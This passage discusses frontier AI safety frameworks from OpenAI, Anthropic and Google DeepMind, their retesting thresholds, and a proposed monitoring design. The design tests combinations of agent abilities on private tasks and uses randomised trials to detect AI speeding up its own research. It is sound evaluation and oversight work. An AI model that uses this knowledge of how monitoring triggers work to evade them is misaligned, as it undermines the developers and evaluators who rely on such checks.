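OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set its highest level for self-improvement at fully automated AI research. One sign of this would be achieving a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. The framework also covered agent systems and significant changes in how OpenAI deploys a model. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI added a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.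 These reviews are tied to the stages leading up to a model's release, but developers can also build a better scaffold for a model that is already public.

Earlier frameworks included explicit schedules for retesting. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for retesting after a sixfold increase in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised their rules.

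Anthropic's original 2023 policy also set a safety margin in compute. Such a margin works best if abilities rise smoothly as compute grows. In the earlier example, one year of progress added 9 points while a leap in judgment would add 49, so a margin based on past gains would be far too small. None of these provisions requires testing combinations of abilities with a weak one artificially supplied. Such tests would give a better idea of the margin needed.

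### A practical monitoring design

A company or outside evaluator could start with 400 tasks that it keeps private and unchanged, including some that are too hard for current agents. It would choose three abilities in advance, such as judgment, memory and self-correction, and test all eight combinations of their ordinary and strengthened versions. Experts could supply the judgment, as long as they did not reveal the answer.

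Running every task once in every combination takes 3,200 runs, about three times as many as one of METR's time-horizon evaluations. For success rates near 50%, the average interaction of each pair would have a standard error of at most about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect an interaction of 10 points about 80% of the time. The evaluator would repeat the experiment on each new model and after each major scaffold improvement. They would also rerun the previous model to check that changes in the testing setup had not caused any difference in the results.

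Before seeing any results, the evaluator would choose log-odds for tracking interactions and percentage points for judging practical consequences, and would state which result would trigger a response and what that response would be. Suppose a company requires extra precautions once an agent can complete 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. Under the product rule, the agent in the example would reach 50% when its judgment reached 62%. The company could introduce them earlier, when judgment reaches 40% and the agent's score is still 32%.

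The trigger should not depend on the product rule being correct. Testers can check the rule by having experts make a randomly chosen share of the decisions and measuring how the score rises as that share grows. They can also confirm any alarm on a second set of tasks. If each round of testing has a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, requiring a positive result in both rounds cuts the false-positive rate to 0.25% but lowers the chance of detection to 64%.

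An evaluator could first try the design cheaply on models from 2024 and 2025, recording a forecast for each successor and comparing the errors with those from extrapolating a simple trend. If the interactions did not improve the forecasts, evaluators would have little reason to use them as an alarm. For current models, the evaluator would need access before release. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration at Anthropic is much harder to see without its internal models.

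Detecting feedback, in which one generation of AI speeds up work on the next, requires a different experiment. A laboratory could randomly assign some research projects to use its newest model and others to use the previous one, with equal staff and computing power. If the projects with the newer model produced better improvements or finished sooner, that would be direct evidence of feedback. Repeating the comparison with each generation would show whether the effect was growing.
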